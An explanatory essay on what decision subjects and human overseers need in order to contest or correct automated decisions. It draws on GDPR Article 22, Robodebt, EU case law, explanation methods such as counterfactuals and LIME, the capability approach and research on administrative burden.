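# Minimum competences needed to contest or oversee automated decisions

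## Automated decisions, the people who contest them and the people who oversee them

An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes wholly or largely by itself, whether or not it uses machine learning. Lenders use such decisions to grant or refuse credit, platforms to remove posts and close accounts, and governments to pay, stop or reclaim welfare benefits. The software makes mistakes, and lawmakers have tried to keep people able to correct them. They let the person affected contest the decision, which means challenging it with reasons before someone who can change it. They also require some organizations to assign a human to oversee the software. Both safeguards depend on someone noticing that a decision is wrong and having enough knowledge, information, means and authority to act on it. The question of minimum competences is how much of each that person needs.

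Suppose a woman receives a monthly housing benefit. The benefit agency's software compares the income she declares with the wages her employer reports to the tax office. One month, her employer pays her back wages from the previous year. The software treats the sum as ordinary monthly pay, finds a mismatch with her declaration, flags the claim as suspicious and stops the payment. She receives a letter with a reference number and a deadline. The flag also appears in a caseworker's queue, along with a few hundred others.

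Two people could correct this small mistake. The claimant knows about the back wages, but nobody has told her that they triggered the flag. The caseworker can see the flag and probably knows how the rules treat back wages, but he doesn't know that she received any. The mistake will be corrected only if she objects and her information reaches somebody who can use it, or if he doubts the flag and investigates. Otherwise the payment stays stopped and nobody learns that anything went wrong. The claimant is a *decision subject*, the person an automated decision is about. The caseworker is an *overseer*, whose job is to monitor the system and to correct, override or stop it.

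Australia ran a real system similar to this invented example. For four years the government matched welfare payments against tax returns and automatically raised debts from the results, a scheme now called Robodebt. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) uses it to show how little a right of review can achieve. People who received a debt letter could appeal to an administrative tribunal, which overturned some of the debts. But the letters pressed them to prove that they owed nothing, although the law put the burden of proof on the government, and many never contested their debts. The system kept running until a class action led the government to concede that it was unlawful and to agree to refunds.

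### The rights on paper

The best-known legal right to contest automated decisions is in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. The article gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, guidance from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, says an organization may still make such decisions with the person's express consent, when a contract makes them necessary, or when EU or national law authorizes them. For decisions based on consent or contract, the regulation's *Chapter III Rights of the data subject* requires the organization to let the person, at a minimum, obtain human intervention, express his or her point of view, and contest the decision.

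The claimant may be in a weaker position than this suggests. A state benefit will usually come under the exception for decisions that a law authorizes, and the regulation then requires only that the law contain "suitable measures" to protect her. The Irish regulator says these measures *may* include human intervention. So whether she can insist that a person look at her case depends on her country's benefits legislation.

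Article 22 is also limited to decisions that are "solely" automated. It does not apply if a caseworker makes the decision and the software only advises him, which gives an organization a reason to point to a human somewhere in the process. Courts then have to determine what that person did. Four Uber drivers brought such a case after the company's systems flagged them for suspected fraud and they lost their accounts. Turki (2026) reports in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* that, for three of the four, the court found Uber had not demonstrated meaningful human intervention. Nobody had heard the drivers' side, and Uber had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome.

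Article 22 itself may change under the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. At present, if a company says it needed to automate a decision, people can object that a human could have made it equally well. Turki explains that under the proposal this objection would no longer be enough by itself. It is unclear whether the change will survive. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, found that an early compromise text in the Council, where the member states negotiate, appeared to have dropped the changes to the structure of Article 22. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reported that the Council agreed its position in October 2026. The European Parliament had yet to settle its own.

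Human oversight differs from human intervention. Under Article 22, a human intervenes after the decision, at the decision subject's request. An overseer watches the system while it operates and should act whether or not anyone complains. If the claimant forgets about the letter, her right to contest won't help her, but a caseworker who double-checks the flag still might.

### Competence and capability

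Even if the claimant's national law gives her all three safeguards, she may still be unable to contest the decision. Philosophers who write about capabilities use a bicycle as a standard example of this kind of gap. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) explains, how much mobility a person gets from a bicycle depends on whether she ever learned to ride, whether her society accepts women on bicycles, and whether there are decent roads.

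A *functioning* is something a person actually does or is, such as getting about. A *capability* is the real opportunity to achieve a functioning if one chooses to. Whether a bicycle gives someone the capability to get about depends on *conversion factors*. These can be personal (such as physical condition or reading skills), social (such as norms and power relations) or part of the physical surroundings. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen introduced the idea of capability in lectures in 1979, as a criticism of theories that judge how well people are doing by their resources or their happiness. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum built on it a partial theory of justice with a fixed list of ten central capabilities, a step Sen has declined to take.

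A right to contest is a resource, like the bicycle in Sen's example. This extends Sen's idea slightly, since he most plausibly had tangible goods in mind, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy there is no reason to exclude intangible resources. Its example of voting is close to the claimant's situation. If a woman has the right to vote and nobody stops her, but the polling station is 200 kilometers away and she has no transport, she has only the formal freedom to vote.

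*Competence* is narrower than capability. It covers what a person knows and can do. For the claimant, this means reading the letter, working out that the back wages caused the flag, and writing two paragraphs to explain them. That makes competence a personal conversion factor, one among several. The claimant may have every competence she needs and still be unable to contest, because nobody answers the agency's phone or because the deadline passes while she is in hospital. Conversely, a claimant who cannot read the letter still has the capability if a nearby advice office will read it to her and write the reply.

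The difference between a capability and a functioning makes capabilities hard to measure. *Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) cites Sarah Myers West's survey of 519 social media users, many of whom had seen a platform remove something they posted. Of these users, 230 appealed and 245 did not. Some of the 245 did not know how to appeal, so they clearly lacked the capability. Others expected no reply, and it is harder to say what was missing in their case. Either the platform's appeal procedure was worthless or they lacked information about it. Anyone who thought the post was not worth an appeal lacked nothing. A count of appeals does not distinguish between these reasons for not appealing.

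The vocabulary of capabilities can also be stretched to fit the caseworker. Capability theorists mostly write about a person's own well-being, and overriding a flag does little for the caseworker's. But some define a capability as the freedom to do or be something, whether or not it is valuable. In that sense, he has the capability to correct the system only if he can recognize a doubtful flag and has the claimant's file, a few minutes to read it, and permission to restart the payment.

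### Why anyone speaks of a minimum

The right to contest a decision and human oversight can both be in place and still achieve nothing. The Houston school district used a statistical system to evaluate its teachers and ended some of their contracts based on the results. The teachers had a constitutional right to due process, but the company that designed the system treated its code and methods as trade secrets. According to *Designing for Contestation* by Lyons and colleagues, twelve teachers and their union had to go to court, where they successfully argued that they had too little information to challenge the decisions meaningfully. Uber is a similar example for oversight, since it employed reviewers but could not show that they were able to change anything.

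A *threshold* is the level of a competence or capability below which a person lacks the required minimum. Setting one lets an auditor or a court check for failures like these. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach*, capability theorists do not presume that an unusual achievement in one dimension makes up for a shortfall in another. For example, a claimant with a law degree cannot object to a decision if the letter about it never arrives, and a caseworker with excellent judgment but no authority cannot restart a stopped payment. An average across all the requirements would hide both failures, so it makes more sense to set a threshold for each requirement, though this leaves open how high each one should be.

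In 2019 the Australian government published a discussion paper with eight voluntary principles for the ethical use of AI. One was contestability, which the paper described as an efficient process for challenging the use or output of an algorithm. Lyons and colleagues read the 116 published responses and analyzed the 65 that mentioned contesting, appeals, redress or similar terms. Some respondents saw contestability as an ethical principle in its own right, while others saw it as a tool for fairness or accountability. Many thought efficiency was not enough and wanted a procedure that is clear, easy to access and affordable. A couple of them wanted the government to support people in using it. Numerous respondents also wanted the government to educate the general public about AI. The consultancy KPMG proposed a program to teach people what a probabilistic system is, what rights they have when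 AI harms them, and how to tell when someone is infringing those rights.

Public education raises a claimant's competence, while a more accessible procedure lowers the competence she needs. If the agency's letter gave the reason for the flag and showed the two income figures side by side, she could spot the back wages without knowing anything about software. She would also have the information in the week she needed it, whereas a public course might have reached her years earlier or not at all.

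Several respondents doubted how much a right to contest can achieve. The Gradient Institute, a research organization, observed that such rights only give people an opportunity, and that some have less knowledge, money or time to use it than others. KPMG's Future AI Forum did not want the burden to rest solely on victims. Many respondents also wanted independent oversight. Several insisted on human review, though there were also warnings that human reviewers tire, grow complacent, have their own biases and cannot keep up with large numbers of cases. Lyons and colleagues add a concern from the AI Now Institute that governments have used the existence of an appeals process as a reason to resist oversight and reform.

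These responses are weak evidence about claimants. Most came from academics and companies, and the researchers warn that the views of the people most exposed to automated decisions are largely missing. The responses are also only opinions about what would help, and nobody tested whether people who understand probabilistic systems contest wrong decisions more often or win more often.

### Entitlement and qualification

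People who call for minimum competences can mean an *entitlement* or a *qualification*, which have almost opposite consequences. An entitlement is something that others must secure for a person. Under Nussbaum's threshold, for example, governments owe everyone each central capability at least up to a minimum level. When a person lacks access to one of them, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the failure is society's. A qualification is something a person must have before taking on a role. A driving test sets this kind of minimum, and people who fail it should not be allowed to drive.

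It makes sense to require a qualification of the caseworker, because he has power over other people's income. If he cannot tell a doubtful flag from a sound one, claimants suffer, though they had no say in his appointment. The agency can train him first or give the job to someone else. These reasons do not apply to the claimant. She did not choose to be flagged, nobody better qualified can take her place, and her right to contest the decision exists to protect her against the agency. The law does restrict who may contest a decision, but the restriction is based on their stake in it. In Australian administrative law, a person needs standing, for example because the decision affected her, but she does not have to show any skill.

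If an agency required decision subjects to show some understanding of the system before it would hear them, those who failed would tend to be people with little schooling, money or time. Lyons and colleagues note that automated decisions, particularly those of governments, often fall disproportionately on vulnerable people, so the requirement would deny a hearing to many of those most likely to need one. Errors in their cases would never come to light, and the system would look more accurate than it was.

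Such a test can arise without any agency announcing it. Robodebt letters that pressed people to prove they owed nothing favored those who had kept years of payslips and could use them to make an argument. Another part of the Digital Omnibus could have a similar effect, because it would give employers broader grounds for refusing workers' requests for their own data. According to a study for the European Trade Union Institute that Turki describes, workers may then have to draft more specific requests, challenge refusals or find legal help to obtain information their employer already holds. In practice, workers would have to be able to do these things to get their data, and those with the least education and money would be the most likely to fail.

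An entitlement can be met in different ways. Some of the Australian respondents wanted lawyers and other groups to be able to contest a decision on someone's behalf. If an adviser writes the claimant's objection, the claimant has what she is owed, even if she never learns what a probabilistic system is. One might then reasonably require the adviser to have a qualification. The caseworker's position is less flexible, because whoever reviews the flag has to be competent to review it. But he also has claims against the agency, because training can't give him access to a file or the power to restart a payment. Uber's reviewers may have been well qualified, but the company would still have lost over what it had given them to work with.

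## What a person must know to contest a decision

To get her housing benefit back, the claimant has to learn that software made the decision, then get the reasons for it, understand them, see a possible fault, turn the fault into an argument, file the argument, and find someone who will hear it. *Arguing with AI* (Diakopoulos, 2026) divides the process into six steps. A person discovers a harmful decision, may ask for an explanation, considers whether to challenge the decision, and presents an argument. The system may then justify the decision, and finally someone settles the dispute. Diakopoulos calls this process idealized. In practice, the organizations that run these systems may withhold information, play down the harm, blame their staff or stall.

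To see how a chain like this behaves, suppose automated decisions have wronged 1,000 people and some of the steps are merged to leave five. The table gives the chance that a person who reaches each step will pass it. These chances are made up for illustration.

| Step | Chance of passing | People left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Learns of the automated decision | 0.7 | 700 |
| Gets the reasons and understands them | 0.5 | 350 |
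| Sees a possible fault | 0.5 | 175 |
| Forms an argument and files it | 0.4 | 70 |
| Gets a hearing and a correction | 0.6 | 42 |

Only 42 people get a correction, even though no single step looks disastrous. Another 930 never file anything. An agency that looked only at its own records would see 70 objections, most of them successful, and might conclude that its errors are rare and its appeals procedure works well.

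A near-zero chance of success at one step limits the whole process, however good the other steps are. If the agency introduced an online form so bad that only 2 in 100 of the people who have seen a fault managed to submit an objection, corrections would fall from 42 to about 2. Even if every other step worked perfectly, there would be only 20 corrections, less than half the mediocre chain's 42.

The model is crude, partly because some people skip steps. For example, the claimant might phone to complain without knowing that software was involved, and a clerk might find the back wages. People who fail at one step are probably also more likely to fail at the next, so telling all 1,000 people about the decision would probably produce fewer than the 60 corrections the model predicts. Even if everyone who learned of the decision understood the reasons and saw the fault, only 168 people would get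 a correction. Many of the others would give up before filing, for lack of time, money or confidence.

### What decision subjects ask for

*Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 21 people who had rented out their homes for short stays. The interviews were about a system that Amsterdam had designed but, as of January 2024, had not put into use. When someone reported an address, a statistical model would estimate the probability of an illegal holiday rental, and civil servants would decide whether to investigate. Each participant received a mock first warning letter from the city where they rented out a home, with a possible fine of up to 21,750 euros and six weeks to object by phone. The researchers then showed them an information sheet about the system, which included a list of factors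 that had raised the risk score and a number for each, such as +3.87 for the street code and +0.63 for the floor area.

All the participants first wanted to know why the system had flagged them, and the list of factors didn't satisfy them. "Tell me the things I have actually missed," one of them said. They needed to know what they had supposedly done wrong to decide how to respond. Someone with a rental license can send a copy, while someone who never rented out the home has to prove that nothing happened. Only in the latter scenario did some participants begin to question the system itself.

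The researchers had chosen 21 people, seven each with low, medium and high *AI literacy*, the skills, knowledge and understanding needed to use AI or deal with its effects in an informed way. Those with low AI literacy mostly had no interest in how the model worked, because they didn't see how knowing this would help them object. People in the middle group wanted to know about the data so that they could ask about bias and privacy. Even most of the participants with high AI literacy doubted that they could use technical details in an objection. The exceptions had worked on fairness in AI and knew which of a developer's choices are open to dispute, so general technical knowledge did not seem to be enough.

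This was a small study of an imagined dispute, and 13 of the 21 participants had a background in computer science, engineering or law. For *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) recruited 24 people closer to the claimant's situation, from a job agency and an apartment complex where mainly retirees live. Each participant heard about either an algorithm that predicts job seekers' chances of employment or a health-monitoring wristband for older people, and had to decide whether it should be adopted. They could ask questions in two 15-minute rounds, and the lead researcher answered aloud. Participants who saw high risks asked what the people introducing the system intended, while those who saw low risks asked more about how it operated.

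The answers made participants more confident, but they still had trouble finding the information they needed and judging how well they understood it. Some tried to leave the understanding to others. The participants were deciding whether to adopt a system rather than contesting a decision, but the gap between confidence and understanding probably matters for both. Schmude and colleagues also cite a large survey by Bertrand and colleagues, in which lists of weighted factors did not improve people's understanding of an automated financial adviser. *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems* (Yurrita Semperena, 2025) describes a crowdsourced experiment in which explanations and appeal mechanisms made people see a decision process as fairer. An organization might therefore make people feel better informed and more fairly treated without helping them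 find an error.

### The standard in EU law

The main authority on how much an organization must explain is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile operator refused a customer, known as CK, a phone contract for 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her creditworthiness too low. CK asked how the agency had reached this result. The Austrian data protection authority ordered it to tell her, and the agency went to court, arguing that its method was a trade secret. The agency lost in 2019 but gave her no further information, and the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, concluded that she had received enough.

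CK then challenged the city's decision in a Viennese court, which appointed an expert. The expert thought she should get the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also thought the agency should supply a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could verify this information. She had reason to check it, because the information she had received suggested that her credit standing was very good, while the assessment behind the refusal implied that she could not afford 10 euros a month.

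The EU Court held that people have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and let them understand which of their data went into the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. An organization cannot use the complexity of its system as an excuse. The Court suggested that in a case like CK's, it could be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the agency believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much she may see.

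A statistician could use the expert's list to check the agency's account, but CK could probably do little with it alone. She can read the Court's version, but she is less able to check whether it is true. Her separate right to see her data, including the credit profile itself, partly remedies this. If the operator used a different assessment from the one the agency described to her, the agency must also explain how it arrived at the one the operator used.

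The Court held that the organization must make its explanation intelligible, so CK does not have to learn statistics to understand it. But the judgment concerns decisions based solely on automated processing, and it sets no test of whether a particular person has understood the explanation.

### Three ways to explain one refusal

An explanation can be easy to understand and still not help. Suppose a bank refuses a loan whenever an applicant's monthly debt repayments exceed 40 percent of monthly income. Its records show that one applicant has an income of 1,900 euros and repayments of 840 euros, or 44 percent, so it refuses him. But the 840 euros include 150 for a car loan he has already paid off. His actual repayments are 690 euros, or 36 percent, so he should have received the loan.

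The bank could send him a *list of factors*: income, existing debts, length of employment. He could object to a factor that should not be used, such as his nationality. But the list contains no figures from his file, so he could not see that one of those figures is wrong. Adding weights would show him that debts mattered a great deal, but that might not remind him of the car loan.

The bank could instead send a *counterfactual explanation*, which describes a change in his data that would have changed the outcome, such as "With 200 euros more income you would have been accepted." This is true, because 840 is exactly 40 percent of 2,100, and easy to understand, but it misleads him. He might ask for more hours at work when he should be looking for an old loan agreement. If the bank had written, just as truthfully, that he would have been accepted with repayments of 760 euros or less, he would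 have noticed that his repayments were already below that.

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, discuss a similar mortgage case and conclude that counterfactuals are an inefficient way to find data errors. Many counterfactuals are true of any one refusal, and nothing ensures that the applicant gets the one he needs to find the error. Developers usually select them for *recourse*, which means helping people get a better decision next time, on the assumption that the present one was correct. The bank may also prefer an explanation that does not expose its mistakes, a kind of selection that Sullivan and Kasirzadeh call "explanation hacking".

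If the applicant knows the *decision rule*, he can divide 690 by 1,900 and see that something is wrong, but not which of the bank's figures is wrong. He can also challenge the rule itself. Diakopoulos separates an explanation, which describes how a decision came about, from a justification, which gives reasons why it is acceptable. The applicant might accept the bank's arithmetic and argue that a fair-lending norm should override a policy that looks only at this ratio. But to use the rule, he has to know what the bank counts as a repayment. Few lending models have a rule this short, and nobody can state a model made of hundreds of decision trees in one sentence.

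Showing the applicant his file would work better than any of these. He would see "car loan, 150 euros" and know at once that it was out of date. Huang and Grote recommend that banks ask applicants to confirm their records, then rerun the application after any correction. An applicant can check his records without knowing anything about the model, as long as he knows his own finances.

### Can an explanation show that a decision was wrong?

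An applicant can contest a decision more easily when the bank's file contains an error than when the file is correct but he thinks the bank's complicated statistical model has misjudged him. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that the usual explanation methods cannot establish that the model has misjudged him.

They distinguish two ways a refusal can be incorrect. Let *x* be the facts the bank uses about an applicant, and *p(x)* the true probability that someone with those facts will repay. The bank doesn't know *p(x)*, so it uses a model's estimate, *p̂(x)*, and lends if the estimate is above a threshold *τ*, say 0.9. A refusal is *epistemically incorrect* if *p(x)* is above the threshold. For example, the model might estimate 0.85 when the true probability is 0.93. A refusal is *normatively incorrect* if this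 particular applicant would have repaid. A refusal can be normatively incorrect but epistemically correct. If the true probability is 0.85, the refusal follows the bank's policy, but the applicant may be one of the 85 in 100 who would have repaid.

Suppose a counterfactual shows a refused applicant that the model would have accepted someone almost identical to him. This does not prove that his refusal was an error. If the two ought to get the same decision, the model must be wrong about one of them, but that may be the other person, who should perhaps have been refused too. And sometimes similar people should be treated differently, such as a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old who apply for a loan.

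Freiesleben and colleagues reach an even weaker result for LIME, a method that uses a simple weighted sum to approximate how a model behaves for people similar to a given person. LIME might indicate that asking for a larger loan raised the applicant's chances, which seems absurd. Under certain conditions, this proves that the model's probabilities are wrong for someone similar to the applicant, but correcting them might not change any decisions.

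The reasoning is valid, but how much it helps in practice depends on what the applicant has to prove. Huang and Grote distinguish evidence sufficient to trigger a review from evidence sufficient to overturn a decision, and they require only the first. This seems the right standard for an ordinary person, since a reviewer can examine things that the applicant cannot. Even so, an error on a nearby case is weak evidence. Freiesleben and colleagues point out that most models make errors somewhere, so if an error were enough for a review, almost everyone could demand one.

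Freiesleben and colleagues' negative result also covers explanations combined with general intuitions, such as "similar people should be treated alike". But people can also combine an explanation with facts about themselves. If the applicant reads that repayments of 760 euros would have been low enough, and has a bank statement showing 690, they have strong evidence that the data were wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues accept wrong data as a ground for reversal if correcting the data would change the outcome. A counterfactual can therefore lead to a successful challenge, but only if the bank happens to supply a useful one.

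*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) raises a different objection. LIME and SHAP, two common methods for weighting factors, build an approximation of the model, so a person who disputes the explanation is disputing the approximation. Small changes in someone's data can also produce a very different explanation while the prediction stays the same. This is a serious problem for lists of weighted factors, but less so for counterfactuals, because anyone with access to the model can check a counterfactual by entering the changed data.

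Besides wrong data, Freiesleben and colleagues propose two kinds of evidence that would justify reversing a decision. One is disagreement between equally good models. Developers make many arbitrary choices when they train a model, and different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals. Suppose the bank trains 100 such models, and 70 refuse the applicant while 30 accept him. Whichever answer is correct, at least 30 of the models are wrong about him. If the bank has no reason to prefer the model it used, the chance that such a model misjudges him is at least 30 percent. But this lower bound can never exceed 50 percent, so it cannot by itself show that a refusal is more likely wrong than right. It seems to be a better reason for a careful review than for a reversal. Only the bank can produce this evidence, whatever the applicant knows.

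The other kind is *overruling evidence*, a relevant fact that the system did not consider. A student accused of cheating might show her professor earlier drafts of her essay. The claimant's back wages are similar evidence, and she would see their importance as soon as she learned what had triggered the flag.

It can be hard to see which fact matters. Huang and Grote imagine a vegan named Yaojun, for whom a hospital's model predicts a high risk of chronic fatigue. Vegan diets tend to contain less iron, and a lack of iron can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that in their example leaves patients with too much iron, so the usual pattern doesn't apply to him. To notice this, he has to know something about diet, anemia and his own illness, and a course on machine learning would not help him much.

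Huang and Grote would let people put a limited number of "what if" questions to the model, with help from someone who has legal, statistical and subject knowledge. The helper would ask about facts the person had not realized were important, as a doctor does when taking a medical history. The limit is needed because unlimited questions could let someone reconstruct the model or infer private information. The helper costs money, and Huang and Grote leave open how much is acceptable.

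### Does anyone owe her an explanation?

In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that people have a moral right to explanations, regardless of what the law provides. She holds that a right limits what decision-makers may do. Such a limit must protect an important and widespread interest that is under threat, and do so better than the alternatives would, without imposing too great a burden.

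Vredenburgh is concerned with people's interest in *informed self-advocacy*, the ability to represent their interests and values to decision-makers and to pursue them within an institution. It includes having a say in the rules, planning one's conduct around them, and holding decision-makers to account for mistakes or unfairness. These abilities depend on each other. Spending three years meeting a bank's conditions has little point if nobody can correct the bank when it misapplies them. She thinks the interest is especially important in institutions that people cannot realistically avoid and in which others hold most of the power. One of her examples is a model that Washington, D.C., introduced in 2009 to evaluate teachers. Some teachers lost their jobs because of it and could find nobody to explain why.

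She defends a right to explanations of the rules, the reasons for them, and their effects across a population. Experts would provide these explanations for free, so people would not have to decipher models by themselves. Huang and Grote, citing earlier work by Grote and Paulo, report the objection that ordinary people lack the statistical and subject knowledge to interpret explanations of algorithms correctly. Providing experts partly answers this objection, because a claimant could then use the right without that knowledge. But it also makes the right more expensive, and its cost is one of the points her critics dispute.

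*No right to an explanation*, by Karlan and Kugelberg, denies that such a right exists in most cases and for most kinds of explanation. Other critics object to holding software to a stricter standard than human officials. This objection is weaker against Vredenburgh, who applies her argument to opaque bureaucracies of every kind. Grote and Paulo would rather have independent institutions establish that a system is safe, much as regulators do for medicines. This could prevent many errors, and it would spare individuals a task that few are equipped for. But testing beforehand would not reveal that a particular claimant received back wages in a particular month. Even if the critics are right about explanations of models, she needs to know which facts about her the agency used, because she may be the only person who can tell that they are wrong.

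### What a single case hides

The individual's advantage largely disappears in cases of discrimination. Suppose a bank refuses 30 of every 100 men and 45 of every 100 women with the same finances. If it treated the women as it treats the men, 15 of those 45 women would have received a loan. But none of the 45 can tell whether she is one of the 15. Each knows her own income and debts and has a letter giving a plausible reason for the refusal. To find evidence of discrimination, she would need to compare the women's applications with the men's, which she cannot see.

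In principle, the bank could test a single case by changing only the applicant's sex and running the model again to see whether the answer changes. Huang and Grote argue that if it does, she has grounds to contest the refusal even if her sex was not the main reason for it. But a model may not record sex or race and may instead use something that correlates with them, such as a postal code. It may also disadvantage only people with a certain combination of characteristics. For example, changing only a job applicant's race or only their sex might make no difference, while changing both turns a rejection into an interview. With five yes-or-no characteristics there are 31 combinations to test, and with ten there are 1,023.

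Someone who correctly suspects discrimination may still be unable to prove it. Kyle Behm, whose case Huang and Grote take from Vredenburgh, had bipolar disorder and did badly on the personality tests that employers used to screen applicants for low-skill service jobs. To prove discrimination, he needed to know that the test results had led to his rejection, and to show that his illness had affected the results and was irrelevant to the work. He had old job reports to show that it was irrelevant, but another applicant with the same score might not.

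Silvia Milano and Carina Prunkl's *Algorithmic Profiling as a Source of Hermeneutical Injustice* (2024) identifies a problem that arises even earlier, using the philosopher Miranda Fricker's idea of *hermeneutical injustice*. This occurs when people cannot make sense of what happens to them because their society lacks the concepts for it. Fricker's best-known example is sexual harassment. Before the term existed, women struggled to explain what was wrong with the way men treated them at work. They developed the concept by comparing their experiences. The paper argues that algorithmic profiling obstructs such comparisons because each person sees only the offers, prices or rankings selected for them, which makes a shared pattern hard to notice and name.

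The argument seems strongest where people never learn that a decision took place. Someone who is never shown a job advertisement gets no letter about it and has nothing to show a friend. The argument is weaker for welfare debts and refused loans, because people receive letters and can compare them. Australians who received Robodebt letters eventually brought a class action. Similarly, several people whom Yurrita and colleagues interviewed thought that a group of wrongly flagged homeowners could find patterns in the system's errors, and that challenging the system itself would be more feasible together than alone.

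Groups like this still see only the cases of people who join them. The employer has all the cases, and *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) proposes software that would use them. The software checks hiring decisions from a given period for unequal effects on different groups. For each rejection it flags, it estimates how many points the candidate lost through data that stand in for a protected characteristic, such as race or sex. A rejected candidate who received this estimate would have something specific to challenge without first having to discover the discrimination. But the employer has little reason to volunteer evidence against itself, so the candidate would depend on an outside auditor or regulator with the power to demand it.

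## What a person needs in order to act on an objection

Suppose the agency explains its decision well, and the housing benefit claimant understands that her back wages caused the mistaken flag. To get the mistake corrected, she still has to find out where to send an objection, ask her employer for proof of when she earned the money, write to the agency before the deadline, and cover the rent while she waits. Many people in her position would intend to object but never do so.

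### Three costs of dealing with an administration

Researchers call the trouble people have with official procedures *administrative burden*. Herd and Moynihan (2025), in *Administrative Burdens in the Social Safety Net*, divide it into three costs. *Learning costs* come from finding out what a public service offers and requires. *Compliance costs* are the time and effort people spend on paperwork and other demands. *Psychological costs* are emotions such as stress or shame that come from dealing with the state. The claimant has already borne most of the learning costs. Getting the proof from her employer is a compliance cost, and asking for it may also have a psychological cost if she would rather her employer didn't know she receives benefits.

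Objecting is harder for some people than for others. An accountant might fill in an objection form in ten minutes, while someone with depression might put it off for a month. *Human Capital and Administrative Burden* (Christensen, Aarøe and colleagues, 2019) therefore distinguishes what the state does, such as requiring a form, from the burden a person experiences. An agency cannot tell how hard its appeals procedure is to use from the procedure's design alone.

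Some economists think burdensome procedures can usefully screen out people who value a benefit less, because people weigh the trouble against what they stand to gain. By this reasoning, people who don't appeal mostly have little at stake, and an easier procedure would mainly attract weak appeals. Christensen and colleagues call the evidence for this theory mixed, and some of their examples contradict it. When the US Social Security Administration closed field offices, fewer eligible people applied for benefits. The drop was largest among people with moderately severe disabilities, little education and relatively low incomes, who are unlikely to have been the applicants who needed the money least.

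Christensen and colleagues argue that poverty, illness and old age weaken people's *executive functions*, the mental processes they use to plan, start a task, stick with it and control their emotions. In one laboratory experiment, participants with low incomes did worse on tests of these abilities after imagining they faced a large car repair bill. Indian sugarcane farmers did better on such tests right after the harvest than right before it. Other studies link weaker executive functions to depression, anxiety and chronic pain. Estimates of mild cognitive impairment among people over 65 range from 10 to 20 percent. The events that make people need the state's help therefore also make them worse at getting it. Caseworkers may add to the problem if they mistake a missed deadline for laziness and apply the rules more strictly.

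Christensen and colleagues assembled this theory from other people's findings, and they acknowledge that research on how citizens deal with the state had not directly tested the role of executive functions. Scoring poorly on a test after thinking about an imaginary repair bill is also very different from missing an appeal. But the theory explains why the neediest people often fail to claim, which the economists' theory does not.

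### Knowing and being able to act

In 2017 the WRR, a scientific council that advises the Dutch government, published a report whose title translates as "Knowing is not yet doing". The English version, *Why knowing what to do is not enough* by Keizer, Tiemeijer and Bovens, describes a *capacity to act* that is separate from knowledge and intelligence. This capacity includes setting goals, taking action, persevering and coping with setbacks. Adverse circumstances undermine it. For example, a lawyer going through a divorce may know exactly what an official envelope contains and still leave it unopened for weeks.

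The council wanted the government to design rules that fit people's actual mental capacities, and the government responded with a test for new legislation. *Doenvermogentoets*, a Dutch guide to the test, describes the central question as whether a law makes realistic assumptions about the mental load citizens can bear. For a right to contest, officials might ask whether someone who has just lost her income can collect proof from an employer within two weeks. If she can't, they should change the deadline or the demand for proof. Because the test assesses the law rather than the citizen, it treats the minimum as an entitlement.

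The test is now a quality requirement in the Dutch government's guide to policymaking. The consultancy EMMA evaluated it in 2025 and found that ministries and agencies differ widely in how they apply it. Some have developed their own version, while others have not. Such a test may make officials think about the claimant, but it gives a court no definite threshold to enforce.

An American experiment suggests that people may need help to act, not only information. Myerson, Espeseth and Dague (2025), in *Navigating Medicaid*, studied people who had to renew their Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes. Varying the written reminders made no difference. A phone call offering assistance, made after a postcard or text message, raised renewals by 1 percentage point overall and by 4 points among members of Native American tribes. Among people who sought the assistance, the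 increase was 21 points. Most people did not seek it, though it seems to have worked well for those who did. More than 20 percent of the addresses or phone numbers were potentially wrong, so some people may never have heard about the offer. Renewing is also easier than appealing because it doesn't require arguing that the agency made a mistake.

The state can also remove the task altogether by automating it. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Medicaid renewed people's coverage automatically. According to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Automatic Medicaid renewals increase coverage, reduce procedural denials, and administrative burden* (2025), nearly a third of recipients lost their coverage after this policy ended in 2023, mostly for procedural reasons such as missing paperwork. An evaluation led by Herd and Moynihan found that later efforts to automate more renewals kept eligible people insured.

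### Legal capability

Pascoe Pleasence and Nigel Balmer, who study how people deal with everyday legal problems, use *legal capability*, a broader concept than the capacity to act. It consists of the knowledge, skills, confidence and resources a person needs to deal with a legal problem. It covers more than competence because it includes money for a lawyer as well as the ability to write a letter. It is narrower than a capability in Sen's sense, which also depends on whether anyone at the agency reads the letter.

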